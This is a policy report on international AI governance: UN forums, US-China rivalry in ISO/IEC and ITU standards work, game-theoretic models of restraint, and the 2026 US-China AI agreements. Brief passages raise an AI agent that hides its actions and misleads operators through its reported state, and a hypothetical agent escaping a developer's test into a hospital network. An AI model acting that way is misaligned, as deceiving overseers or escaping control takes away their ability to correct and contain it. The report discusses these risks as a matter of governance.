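| A developer releases a flaw-finding model with weak safeguards | SC 42; scientific panel; Global Dialogue | Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |

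Attacks by governments clearly belong in the Global Mechanism, which exists to discuss them. An attack on a power grid falls under norm (f) whether people or software found the flaw it exploits. The Mechanism is weak in such cases because the accused state can refuse to agree to anything, and a clearer mandate for AI would not change that.

The Security Council can also take up such an attack, and it is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on every member state. At its special session on AI in September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the technology could threaten all of humanity, and he and Altman, the head of OpenAI, appealed for slower development. The United States rejected the idea, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Zagrożenie dla całej ludzkości”. RB ONZ zajęło się AI* (2026). The Council could not have acted on the appeal over an American veto.

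The argument that several forums give several chances is strongest where their procedures differ. Forum shopping helped supporters of the scientific panel because they could use the General Assembly, where they had the votes. The United States could not stop the Assembly from appointing the panel, although it could have done so in a body that required consensus. The panel then published evidence more quickly than any consensus forum probably would have.

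Having more forums helps less than their number suggests, however, because the same few governments sit in nearly all of them and usually raise the same objections. The United States will resist a proposal to restrain American developers whether it is made in the ITU, the General Assembly or the Security Council. Where a majority can overrule that resistance, the result is usually non-binding advice. A majority tried to go further with the 2012 treaty, but did so without the countries that matter most to the subject.

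Dividing the work by type of attacker is a problem because investigators often identify the attacker late in an investigation. Suppose a power grid fails and engineers find that an AI agent entered through an unknown flaw. The agent may belong to a foreign army, a criminal gang or a company whose test went wrong. The panel may not study the case if an army was responsible, while a delegate who raises a company's failed test in the Global Mechanism may be told to wait for the next Dialogue, which could be months away. Nobody knows which rule applies during the first few weeks, when other countries most need to learn how the agent got in and whether their own grids have the same flaw.

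Governments could reduce this problem without creating another body or changing a mandate. The Global Mechanism's thematic group could ask members of the scientific panel to explain what current models can do, and leave the discussion of state conduct to the delegates. States might find it harder to exclude these scientists than a university or a company because the General Assembly appointed them, though the United States voted against their appointment and could object. Governments could also use the directory of contact points to send technical warnings about an attack before anyone had decided who was responsible.

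An accident at a private developer would still be hard to deal with. The panel relied on a fairly well-documented incident for its September brief, but it has no power to demand a company's records. A government whose hospital or power grid was damaged could describe the damage in Geneva or New York, but it would depend on the company's goodwill or on the authorities in the company's home country to find out what had gone wrong inside the laboratory.

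## Whether national rivalry decides technical standards

In December 2021 ISO and IEC published an overview of the main computing methods in AI. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, led the work. Two years earlier the United States had put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it, over its part in the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. The overview still went through SC 42, the AI subcommittee whose secretariat belongs to ANSI, an American organisation. The case appears in Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study, ordered by the US Congress, of Chinese influence on standards.

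People who fear a Chinese takeover of standards bodies will see a sanctioned surveillance company shaping an international text, while those who trust the committees will see engineers from rival countries agreeing on a rather dry overview.

Junhua Zhu, in a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, leans towards the view that national rivalry decides technical standards. Zhu calls AI standards a major battleground and expects ISO and IEC to lose influence as national interests crowd out professional judgement. A stronger version of this view, common in Washington, is that Beijing pays and directs its companies, fills the committees with them, and will leave everyone else building to Chinese specifications unless other governments respond. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, reply that people who hold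 this view misunderstand how the committees work. They think manipulation by Chinese participants is rare and mostly fails, and they worry more that Washington will damage the system by withdrawing public money or trying to shut China out.

### What a country gains from a standard

Patents are the most direct way to make money from a standard. A patent holder can forbid others to use an invention or charge them for it, so when a standard requires the invention, every company that adopts the standard needs a licence. ISO, IEC and the ITU ask holders of such patents to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but the word "reasonable" leaves much room for dispute. Royalties in mobile telephony are large. A company whose technology becomes the standard also gets a head start on its competitors.

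Royalties probably matter less for the AI standards that exist so far. A procedure for assigning responsibility for risk contains little to patent, whereas a radio signal involves many inventions. Royalties could matter more for standards on how AI agents exchange messages or how chips from different makers work together. China had nine national documents on agents in preparation by late 2025, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European office that follows standards work there.

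Companies may also have less to gain from safety standards than from other kinds. Canayaz and Wang (2024) found in *Crafting an AI Compass* that standards for machine-learning methods and data exchange encouraged firms to invest, while frameworks on privacy and social effects discouraged it. If so, a firm that pays for its engineers to travel to standards meetings would rather have them work on data formats than on safety.

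A company also benefits from switching costs when its product already matches a new standard, because it can sell at once while its rivals have to redesign theirs. Standards can lock in customers too. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe Chinese railway companies whose financing packages often require Chinese standards, so that perhaps only Chinese firms have the right equipment to maintain the line afterwards. But they found few documented cases apart from railways. China has also signed many agreements with other governments to recognise each other's standards, but Chinese experts say these agreements have "no substance".

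A government can also use an international standard to protect its home market. If the ITU adopts a Chinese specification, China can require foreign companies to follow it in China and say it is only obeying the WTO rule on using international standards.

The last kind of gain is harder to measure. If a specification for a face-recognition database includes a field for race, every system built to it can sort people by race, and a police force that buys one gets the feature without asking for it. ITIF, a pro-industry think tank in Washington, plays down this worry in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), arguing that governments impose their values through laws and that any country can ignore a standard it dislikes. This is true of the United States or Germany, but less true of a small ministry that has no specialists and copies the ITU's text because it is available.

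### Who holds the posts

The best recent figures for ISO and IEC come from *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), by the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. The centre used more than two decades of annual reports, archived web pages and institutional data to count each country's full committee memberships and leadership posts. The leadership posts are secretariats, which run committees, and convenors, who lead the working groups where experts do the drafting. For the ITU, Exovera counted written contributions to study groups, a broad category that includes new proposals, corrections and comments.

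| Measure | China, earlier | China, later | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees with full membership | 465 in 2005 | 763 in 2024 | More than any major Western country |
| ISO secretariats and convenors | 21 in 1998 | 373 in 2023 | Third-largest share |
| IEC committees with full membership | Similar in 2010 | 195 of 216 in 2024 | Level with Germany and France |
| IEC secretariats | 6 in 2012 | 15 in 2024 | Germany 38, United States 27 |
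| Contributions to ITU study groups | 29% in 2012 | 53% in 2021 | United States around 10% throughout |

Sheehan and Feldgoise measured the same trend earlier and put China on 668 ISO committees in 2021, behind Britain and Germany. Both studies start from 465 committees in 2005, so they appear to measure the same thing, which implies that China joined about 95 more committees in the next three years. The number of secretariats it held grew much less. China ranked sixth in 2021 with 69, slightly fewer than it had in 2016. Most of its new leadership posts were in working groups, where Exovera counted 75 Chinese convenors in 2012 and 226 in 2021. American convenors fell from 534 to 421 over the same years.

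China's rise in these bodies has been dramatic, but it started from almost nothing, and the countries that ran them in 1998 mostly still do. OECD members held 84 per cent of ISO's leadership posts in 2023 and more than 90 per cent of IEC secretariats throughout the past decade. Developing countries appear to be the most underrepresented. Countries outside both China and the OECD had 4.5 per cent of the ISO posts. India, which publishes more science and engineering papers than any country except China and the United States, had 24 ISO posts in 2024 and no IEC secretariat.

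The United States Studies Centre also checked whether China has more posts than its level of technology would suggest, by comparing posts with patents in force and with scientific papers. On both measures, China had fewer posts than expected, while European countries, especially Germany, had more. These comparisons may not be strong evidence, because Chinese subsidies inflate the number of patents and papers.

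 The comparison does suggest that the growth in Chinese posts mostly follows the growth of Chinese industry.

Nationality is also only a rough guide to whose interests an expert represents. An American company may employ engineers in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, each of whom can sit on a different national delegation. Huawei and other Chinese companies at first hired experienced Westerners to represent them. Neither ISO nor IEC publishes who pays the experts, so nobody can count posts by employer.

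### Why posts and proposals can mislead

Chinese officials also count proposals and pay for them. The national standards agency asks Chinese experts to report how many international standards they led, how many votes they cast and how many meetings they attended. In 2022 one district of Beijing offered up to 30,000 yuan, then about $4,700, to any organisation that helped write an international standard. Exovera reports that some government bodies encourage contributors to split their submissions, which makes the totals look higher. Other delegates complain of many weak proposals that solve no real problem.

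Under ITU rules, a country can easily accumulate many supporters, editors and vice-chairs without having to beat other countries, because any number of members can support or edit the same draft and a study group can have several vice-chairs. When there is only one chair to fill, China does about as well as other active countries.

Approval rates are also misleading, because members are more likely to abandon a controversial draft than to formally defeat it. Only two of the 2,766 items on the ITU's standards programme between 2017 and 2022 ended as "not approved", but that count excludes abandoned drafts, which the ITU lists separately as "discontinued".

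Companies may ignore a standard even after it is published. In the mid-2000s China promoted its own alternatives to Wi-Fi and the DVD, and neither caught on. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider companies' ability to ignore a standard the most important protection against manipulation, because if someone forces through a bad one, the industry will usually build things another way. They add that many companies have already stopped following the ITU's standards.

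Raw numbers can also understate Chinese influence. Exovera found that Chinese experts often write the first documents in a new field, such as vocabularies, reference architectures and lists of performance measures. Later authors work with those terms. In 2013 China proposed that JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, study smart cities. Chinese experts led the study and have held every leadership role in the working group that grew out of it. One such group may have more influence than several hundred contributions to the ITU.

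The figures cannot show whether anyone broke the rules. Sheehan and Feldgoise read the comments that 15 private American organisations, mostly industry associations, sent to the US government in 2021. One organisation described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said that such influence existed. Some companies may have kept quiet for fear of losing business in China. There are also clear cases of such influence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal.

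Governments other than China have also abused the system. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that ISO and IEC had adopted as a standard. Several American allies later distrusted the agency enough to oppose two encryption methods it had submitted. Governments also commonly try to steer standards openly. Australia says it wants international standards to reflect its values, and *European standardization in flux* (2026) examines how the EU tries to keep control of AI standards while leaving private bodies to write them.

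### When engineers cooperate and governments do not

In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, Nora von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) tries to explain why rivalry shows up in some talks and not in others. She examines transnational standards bodies, where experts write technical AI standards, and international organisations, where governments discuss ethical standards. American and Chinese experts readily work together in the standards bodies, but their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethics.

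She explains the difference by the organisation's membership, the issues it deals with, and the "games" its members play. The last term comes from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Her empirical analysis, which she calls preliminary, supports the claim that all three factors affect the prospects for cooperation.

Suppose two companies must choose between message formats A and B, and each prefers a different one. Each earns 3 if both use its preferred format, 2 if both use the other, and nothing if they choose differently. They will quarrel over the format, but either deal is better for both than no deal, and neither gains by breaking it once it is made. With a limit on dangerous models, however, each developer may earn most by ignoring the limit while the other obeys, so an agreement is worth little unless someone can check compliance.

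The weakness of this explanation is that its three variables usually occur together. Engineers tend to discuss technical subjects on which everyone gains from agreement, and diplomats tend to discuss the rest, so it is hard to tell which variable explains whether they cooperate. Mixed cases help to separate the variables. Engineers in SC 42 cooperate even though they write about risk and trustworthiness, which are partly ethical subjects, while governments in the ITU have fought bitterly over technical ones. This suggests that the membership matters at least as much as the subject.

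The pattern seems to have continued into 2026. SESEC reports that more than 100 Chinese experts were registered in SC 42 in December 2025. They led two of its five working groups, on data and on computational approaches. They had led work on six published documents and were leading work on five more. Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments were moving further apart, and the US was trying to keep the ITU out of AI governance altogether.

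However, signs of strain appear after the meetings. At the same December gathering, Chinese experts discussed a national standard on the risks of generative AI. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to an SC 42 document on the same subject and used its framework. But an Alibaba Cloud expert said the international specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China and would need substantial changes. Many participants wanted to publish the Chinese standard first to gain a head start.

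Engineers from two countries can cooperate on an international standard and still write different national ones. The shared framework would still have some value, because a company could organise its records once and use them in both markets. It would be much less useful if the countries disagreed about which results count as dangerous.

### Huawei's "New IP"

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules computers use to address and forward packets of data. It does not guarantee when a packet will arrive. Huawei argued that future uses, such as holographic calls and machines that must react almost instantly, would need a better protocol. In 2019 it brought proposals called "New IP" to the ITU, with support from two state-owned phone companies and China's industry ministry.

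Huawei had already promoted New IP inside the ITU. A year earlier, the ITU had set up a group to imagine the networks of 2030. Its chairman, Richard Li, who worked for Huawei's American subsidiary, put New IP on the agenda at the group's first full meeting. ITIF adds that China expected to fail if it led the effort openly, could not get the ITU's Asian members to sponsor it jointly, and persuaded Malaysia to take the lead. China also used technology projects in Africa to win support there.

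The objections were partly technical. The Internet Engineering Task Force and other critics said that Huawei misdescribed the current internet and ignored work already under way. They warned that the new design would split the internet into separate networks that could not easily communicate. The political objection was that a more centralised design would let equipment vendors and governments watch or block traffic. An American industry association called the proposal contrary to US interests.

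Huawei renamed its New IP proposal in July 2020, without much effect. That December, an ITU study group refused to accept any work on it and banned discussion of it until March 2022.

China did not control the ITU, even when it supplied close to half of all contributions. But the committee did not reject the proposal on engineering grounds alone. According to ITIF, companies noticed the danger and alerted the US government, which acted late and then organised opposition with the EU and others. The ITU's staff did not resist the plan. If those governments had paid less attention, a proposal that many internet engineers thought unsound might have gone further.

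### Facial recognition

In 2017 China Telecom, a state-owned company, asked the ITU to start work on face recognition (ITU, *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems*, 2017). Two years later the *Financial Times* obtained documents showing that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and others were proposing ITU standards for face recognition and video surveillance. One draft would have required a database of features including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. Its suggested uses included police checks on people in public places and comparisons of local residents with a list of fugitives.

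Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts went beyond technical specification into policy. Mehwish Ansari of the free expression campaign group Article 19 said that "virtually no" experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection attended the meetings, and that the technology was too immature for a standard. According to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, the standards mattered most in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, where governments often adopt ITU standards as policy. Some African governments had already bought Chinese camera systems.

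The face-recognition draft was due for fast approval, but ITU's entry for it, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*, shows that members moved it in March 2020 to the slower procedure, which requires formal consultation with governments. In April 2021 they agreed to stop work on it. The entry gives no reason, but the timing makes it likely that the critics caused this.

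The ITU kept working on surveillance standards after one draft was stopped. In December 2022 it published *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems*, which grades cameras by their ability to analyse what they film. Critics had fared worse in 2012, when the ITU approved a standard for inspecting the contents of internet traffic, with an option to inspect encrypted traffic, despite the obvious danger to privacy. ITIF notes that it is unclear who uses that standard.

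ITIF concludes that the problem lies with the ITU, because governments decide there, and that ISO and IEC do not draw such complaints. Both disputes support the point about the ITU. The point about ISO and IEC is weaker, because someone has to be present to complain, and few human rights groups can afford to follow years of committee work anywhere. A 2023 UN human rights report advised governments not to endorse standards that might endanger rights, according to IETF's *UN report calls for new era for digital governance*. To follow that advice, a delegation would need someone who can recognise the danger in a technical draft.

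### How far AI standards cover severe risks

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, must set an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibility, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Outside auditors can certify the company, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out how competent those auditors must be. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Certification is some evidence that the company has orderly procedures, but it could not show whether the flaw-finding model Anthropic built the following year was safe to release, because the standard contains no test for that and sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

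ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, has a similar gap. It helps an organisation identify, analyse and monitor risks, but leaves the organisation to decide which ones to look for. A developer could use it to study whether its model helps people make biological weapons, but a careless developer could apply it only to customer complaints.

Chinese experts led the development of ISO/IEC TS 8200, a document on the controllability of automated AI systems, whose title comes closest to addressing loss of control. It covers matters such as whether an operator can observe a system's state and how control passes between the system and a person. This is useful for a vehicle or a factory robot, but less useful for an AI agent that hides what it is doing, because an operator who relies on the system's reported state would be misled.

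Two newer projects may come closer to addressing severe risks. One is SC 42's testing series, which has a planned part on red teaming, and the other is a China-led document on generative AI risks. Both could eventually include guidance for developers on how to look for dangerous abilities. The leading developers are at least in contact with the committee, since ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* list an introduction to the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association.

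The ITU's AI standards mostly cover particular uses. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) describes one on testing medical software and another on fitting machine learning into 5G networks. In 2025 the ITU also issued a specification for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Common benchmarks help buyers compare models, but they would be relevant to severe risk only if they measured dangerous abilities and someone then decided which score was too high.

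China's own standards are little different in this respect. On 8 April 2026, officials met in Beijing with more than 30 senior people from companies and institutes to discuss how to promote Chinese AI standards abroad. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) explains that Chinese companies expanding overseas were struggling with foreign rules and with gaps between Chinese and international standards. Participants concluded that standards had become critical for access to foreign markets. SESEC's account of the meeting does not mention severe risk.

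A Chinese national standard from October 2025 grades companies on how well they manage AI risk. Its core risks are discrimination, biased data, privacy breaches, deepfakes, and feeds that show people only what they already like. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control are not on the list, although the Chinese government framework it partly draws on covers such dangers. The common ground between China and Europe is mainly procedural. The Chinese standard builds on ISO/IEC 23894, as European standards writers do, so a company could use much of the same paperwork in both places.

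National rivalry seems to explain little of this gap. China leads the SC 42 work on generative AI risks, and that work has not provoked a fight like the one over New IP. A more ordinary reason is that committees standardise methods that specialists already agree on, and specialists do not yet agree on how to show that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse. Developers also hold much of the evidence, and a standard usually takes eighteen months to three years to develop, which is slow for AI.

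A different group of countries might move faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three routes to standards for the most advanced models. One uses a group that includes the United States, Britain and Singapore, another brings in China, and the last has a broad membership like SC 42's. The routes can be combined. A few government institutes could try a test on real models, and SC 42 could turn it into a standard once it worked. Countries outside the small group would then at least get a chance to amend the text.

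### Export controls and sanctions

US export rules can apply to meetings where technical standards are written. If an American engineer explains controlled technology to an employee of a company on the Entity List, the government may treat the conversation as an export. When Washington listed Huawei in 2019, some American companies became wary of meetings where Huawei was present. The listing was meant to weaken Huawei, but it gave the company more room to shape the standards. The Commerce Department exempted some standards work in 2020 and widened the exemption in 2022, but the exemption does not cover every controlled technology. Exovera recommended clearer rules that would not unintentionally keep American companies away.

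The controls have not kept Chinese companies out of ISO and IEC work. The US Entity List does not bind the national bodies that choose experts for the two organizations. Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime, all on the list, took part in the Beijing meeting of April 2026, where Huawei reported on progress in SC 42. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that American and European standards experts think trying to exclude China would probably destroy the international system. China would write its own standards, and companies that sell in both markets would have to meet two sets of standards.

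The best argument for some limits concerns security agencies. Exovera found that a Chinese centre that researches software vulnerabilities, overseen by the Ministry of State Security, had led work on an ISO/IEC standard for quantum encryption. An agency that collects software flaws, as the US National Security Agency also does, would be an awkward partner in designing a test for AI models that find them.

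The United States Studies Centre wants governments to tell their experts more clearly what they may discuss about technologies with military uses. For AI, a workable rule might be to let experts discuss a test's method but not its contents. A standard could specify how many attempts a tester makes, what tools the model gets and how the developer reports the results. National institutes could keep the actual vulnerabilities, or the questions about making a pathogen, to themselves. Anyone can buy a copy of a published standard, so including those details would be unsafe even if every country on the committee were an ally.

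## Whether these disputes prevent agreement on severe AI risks

The leading AI powers have no agreement that limits how dangerous the models that companies build or release can be. One explanation is that disputes over forums, mandates and technical standards have prevented a deal that governments could otherwise have reached. Another is that governments are racing to develop more capable AI and would refuse limits in any forum. In that case, the disputes result from the race, and settling them would change little.

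What diplomats should do depends on which explanation is right. Moving a proposal to a less contested body or removing a provocative word should help if the disputes are what prevents agreement. If the race is the cause, the same governments will refuse the same proposal wherever it is raised, and diplomats would do better to work on ways of checking whether a rival keeps its word.

*The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) comes closer to blaming the disputes. It argues that states, international organisations and companies compete to set rules that suit them, which produces many overlapping initiatives and summits that often yield only symbolic declarations. It adds that weak rules can intensify the race, because governments and companies push further when nobody can stop them. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, a survey of how states use AI in cyberattacks,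 is closer to the other view. It credits the UN and smaller coalitions with useful work on norms, but expects limited results while the main AI cyber powers are unwilling to accept limits on their capabilities.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government objects to the forum or wants no limits on its AI, because a government that wants no limits can claim that its objection is to the forum.

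### Choosing a standard and agreeing to hold back

Deadlock can come from two different problems, which the payoff tables below illustrate with hypothetical numbers. Each cell gives country A's payoff followed by country B's, and higher numbers are better.

Illustration: choosing a standard

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's standard | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's standard | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

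As with the two companies' message formats, both countries do better sharing either standard than using different ones. Once both use A's standard, country B's payoff would drop from 3 to 1 if it switched alone, so nobody has to police the agreement. Nand Mulchandani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, told China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, in 2026 that incompatible American and Chinese AI standards would be "a lose-lose situation for everyone". Mobile phones, by contrast, work abroad because companies settled on common protocols.

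In this kind of problem, the dispute itself can prevent agreement, because each country may hold out hoping the other gives in. Country B does better by insisting on its own standard unless it thinks the chance that A will insist is above 60 per cent, and the same is true for A. If each insists with exactly that probability, they end up with different standards 52 per cent of the time and each earns 2.2 on average. If they had agreed beforehand that one would give way, that country would have earned 3 and the other 4.

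Illustration: restraint

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint, where restraint means holding back an AI model that finds software flaws until outsiders have tested its safeguards. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. B faces the same payoffs, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both restrained. Moving the talks from Geneva to New York would not change these payoffs.

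Inspections can change these incentives. Suppose B has a probability *p* of catching A's cheating early enough to start racing again, which cuts A's payoff from 4 to 2. Cheating then earns A an average of 4 − 2*p*, which is less than the 3 it earns from mutual restraint if *p* is above one half. Inspectors would therefore not have to catch every breach. But a country that expects its rival to race from the start still does best by racing, so a good inspection system makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

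Much also depends on whether governments accept payoffs like these. Cheating is tempting only if the winner of the race can benefit from winning. If A's leaders thought an uncontrolled model was likely to harm A itself, and put that harm at 2, their payoff from cheating would fall to 2, below the 3 they would get from restraint. They would then hold back even without inspectors, at least as long as B did too. Officials who fear losing control of AI and officials who mainly fear losing to China therefore disagree partly about which problem they face.

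### How a disputed forum can sink a cheap deal

Some agreements on AI risk do not require restraint. Two governments, A and B, could promise to tell each other about serious AI accidents without slowing either of them down. Suppose this deal is worth 1 to each, but they can only sign it in a forum that B leads, and A expects its signature to serve as a precedent for giving that forum more authority over AI. If A considers the precedent a loss of 2, signing leaves it with −1, so it refuses a deal whose content it likes. B cannot solve this by compensating A, because B gains only 1, and giving all of it to A would leave A no better off than if it had not signed.

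If the governments separate the two questions and sign somewhere neutral, each gains 1. Political scientists call tying one subject to another "issue linkage." Such linkage gives the United States a reason to avoid even a harmless text on AI accidents in the ITU, since it has been trying to stop the agency from treating AI governance as part of its mandate. China could have a similar reason not to join a text written by the G7, because it says rules for AI should come from the UN.

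Linking subjects can also make a deal possible. Suppose a limit on risky models would benefit a rich country by 3 units and set a poorer one back by 1 through slower access, while a training programme would benefit the poorer country by 2 and set the rich one back by 1. If the proposals were offered separately, the poorer country would refuse the limit and the rich one would refuse the programme. As a package, they would leave the rich country better off by 2 and the poorer one by 1. Separating subjects therefore makes sense when a precedent is the obstacle, but not when one side needs something in return.

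These examples make the test of whether a government will discuss a subject elsewhere more precise. If disputes over forums prevent agreement, deals that require governments to give up little should fail in contested bodies and succeed outside them. If the AI race prevents agreement, deals that require restraint should fail everywhere.

### What has carried over from the cyber talks

In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (March 2023), Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had recently been a White House legal adviser, discusses governments' use of AI in security decisions. She considers the popular comparison with nuclear arms control deeply flawed and predicts that efforts to regulate this use will more closely resemble those to regulate hostile cyber operations. Based on the cyber talks, she thinks global agreement on acceptable uses will be very difficult "absent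 an international crisis".

Deeks expects states to address AI risks mostly through domestic measures, with modest cooperation among close allies. Small groups of like-minded countries would build their AI tools in line with their own values, and put less effort into binding legal agreements. Against adversaries who misuse AI, they would rely on espionage, covert action, sanctions and prosecution.

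Much of this forecast still looks right. Governments have mostly written their own rules for AI, and the UN's members have not agreed on any limits to how a state uses it in a conflict. But the cyber disputes may not have caused this. Cyber tools and military AI are both software, which a government can develop in secret and copy easily. That alone might make both hard to regulate.

The Open-Ended Working Group's talks provide more direct evidence that one dispute affected the other. The EU and several developing countries wanted to prioritize emerging AI threats. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the United States and Israel opposed treating them in depth, arguing that AI was outside the mandates of both the group and the forum due to succeed it. The disagreement over mandates thus limited discussion of AI-enabled attacks among states that shared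 an interest in stopping them.

The American and Israeli objection over the group's mandate seems to have done modest damage. In its final report, the group still noted that AI had lowered the barriers to malicious activity, and that AI systems and their training data need protection. Delegations raised AI again when the Global Mechanism met in 2026. The objection made the group's work on AI less detailed and perhaps slower, which is a real loss when attackers' methods change every few months. But no one in the group was proposing a limit on dangerous models, and it is hard to find an agreement on severe risk that the objection prevented.

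### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China disagree about nearly everything in the cyber talks, yet they provide the best evidence that such disputes do not automatically prevent agreement on AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), cites a dialogue on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

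By the end of Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments had agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The visit began on the day Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council against global governance of AI. The agreement is the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

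The U.S. and Chinese governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version has an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly identical, except that the next exchange was to take place "by" November in one and "in" November in the other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's list does not mention that agreement or use the term.

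Each government published its own version in its own vocabulary, whereas a UN text would have required them to settle on one word. Neither had to accept a precedent about who governs AI, because the agreement gives no institution any authority. This fits the linkage example well.

But the channel also commits each side to very little. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese hospital's network, for example, the texts leave open whether a private company's accident would count, and whether the US government should call before it knows what happened. The governments connected by the Cold War hotline, to which some people have compared the channel, had a clearer idea of what they feared.

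Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's article attributes the earlier statement to Xi alone and does not mention this agreement.

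| Commitment | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' written accounts, September | Which risks to discuss, and who attends |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts, September | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China's written account, September | The memorandum itself, which the two militaries still had to conclude |
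| AI under human control | China's written account, November, as Xi's words | Whether Trump agreed, and what control requires |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions | Bessent's interview, November | Which decisions count, and how either side could check |

Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The word "major" could exclude a great deal. A missile strike would surely count as major, but an officer might not count the use of malware that autonomously times an attack to disable a power grid. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

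An unwritten promise that nobody can check does little to remove the temptation to cheat. The promise may still hold, because generals usually want to control their own weapons. But if both armies would have kept people in charge without it, the promise is poor evidence that the two governments can restrain each other.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders the United States opposed global regulation of AI, in the same city and on the same day that he met Xi. He rejected rules in front of a multilateral audience but discussed safety in a bilateral meeting, which supports the view that the forum matters to Washington. The content also differed, however, since Xi was not asking Trump to regulate American companies.

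The two countries kept competing over AI in the meantime. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to their improved relations. According to Faisal, Bessent treated the military understanding as separate from the competition for AI supremacy. The two governments have managed to discuss accidents and human control while each tries to stay ahead, but neither has offered to slow down.

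Distance from the UN also does not fully explain the September deal. The same summit produced an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and both leaders wanted results to announce. Including the AI items in a larger package may have made them easier to agree on.

### What rivals could safely work on together

Governments sometimes refuse to cooperate because the work itself could help a rival, a concern separate from disputes over forums or precedent. Bucknall, Siddiqui and their co-authors tried to establish where this danger is greatest. One of the co-authors, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

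Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint research on AI safety. Could it make the most advanced AI more capable in general? Could it help a rival catch up or pull ahead? Could it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid? Could it let a partner do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software? They apply these questions to four areas of research.

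| Area | Example | Main danger of working with a rival | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments may steer the text to suit their own industries | Less challenging |
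| Shared infrastructure | A computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to build more capable or harmful systems | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | Testing methods may show a rival how to get more out of a dangerous model | More challenging |

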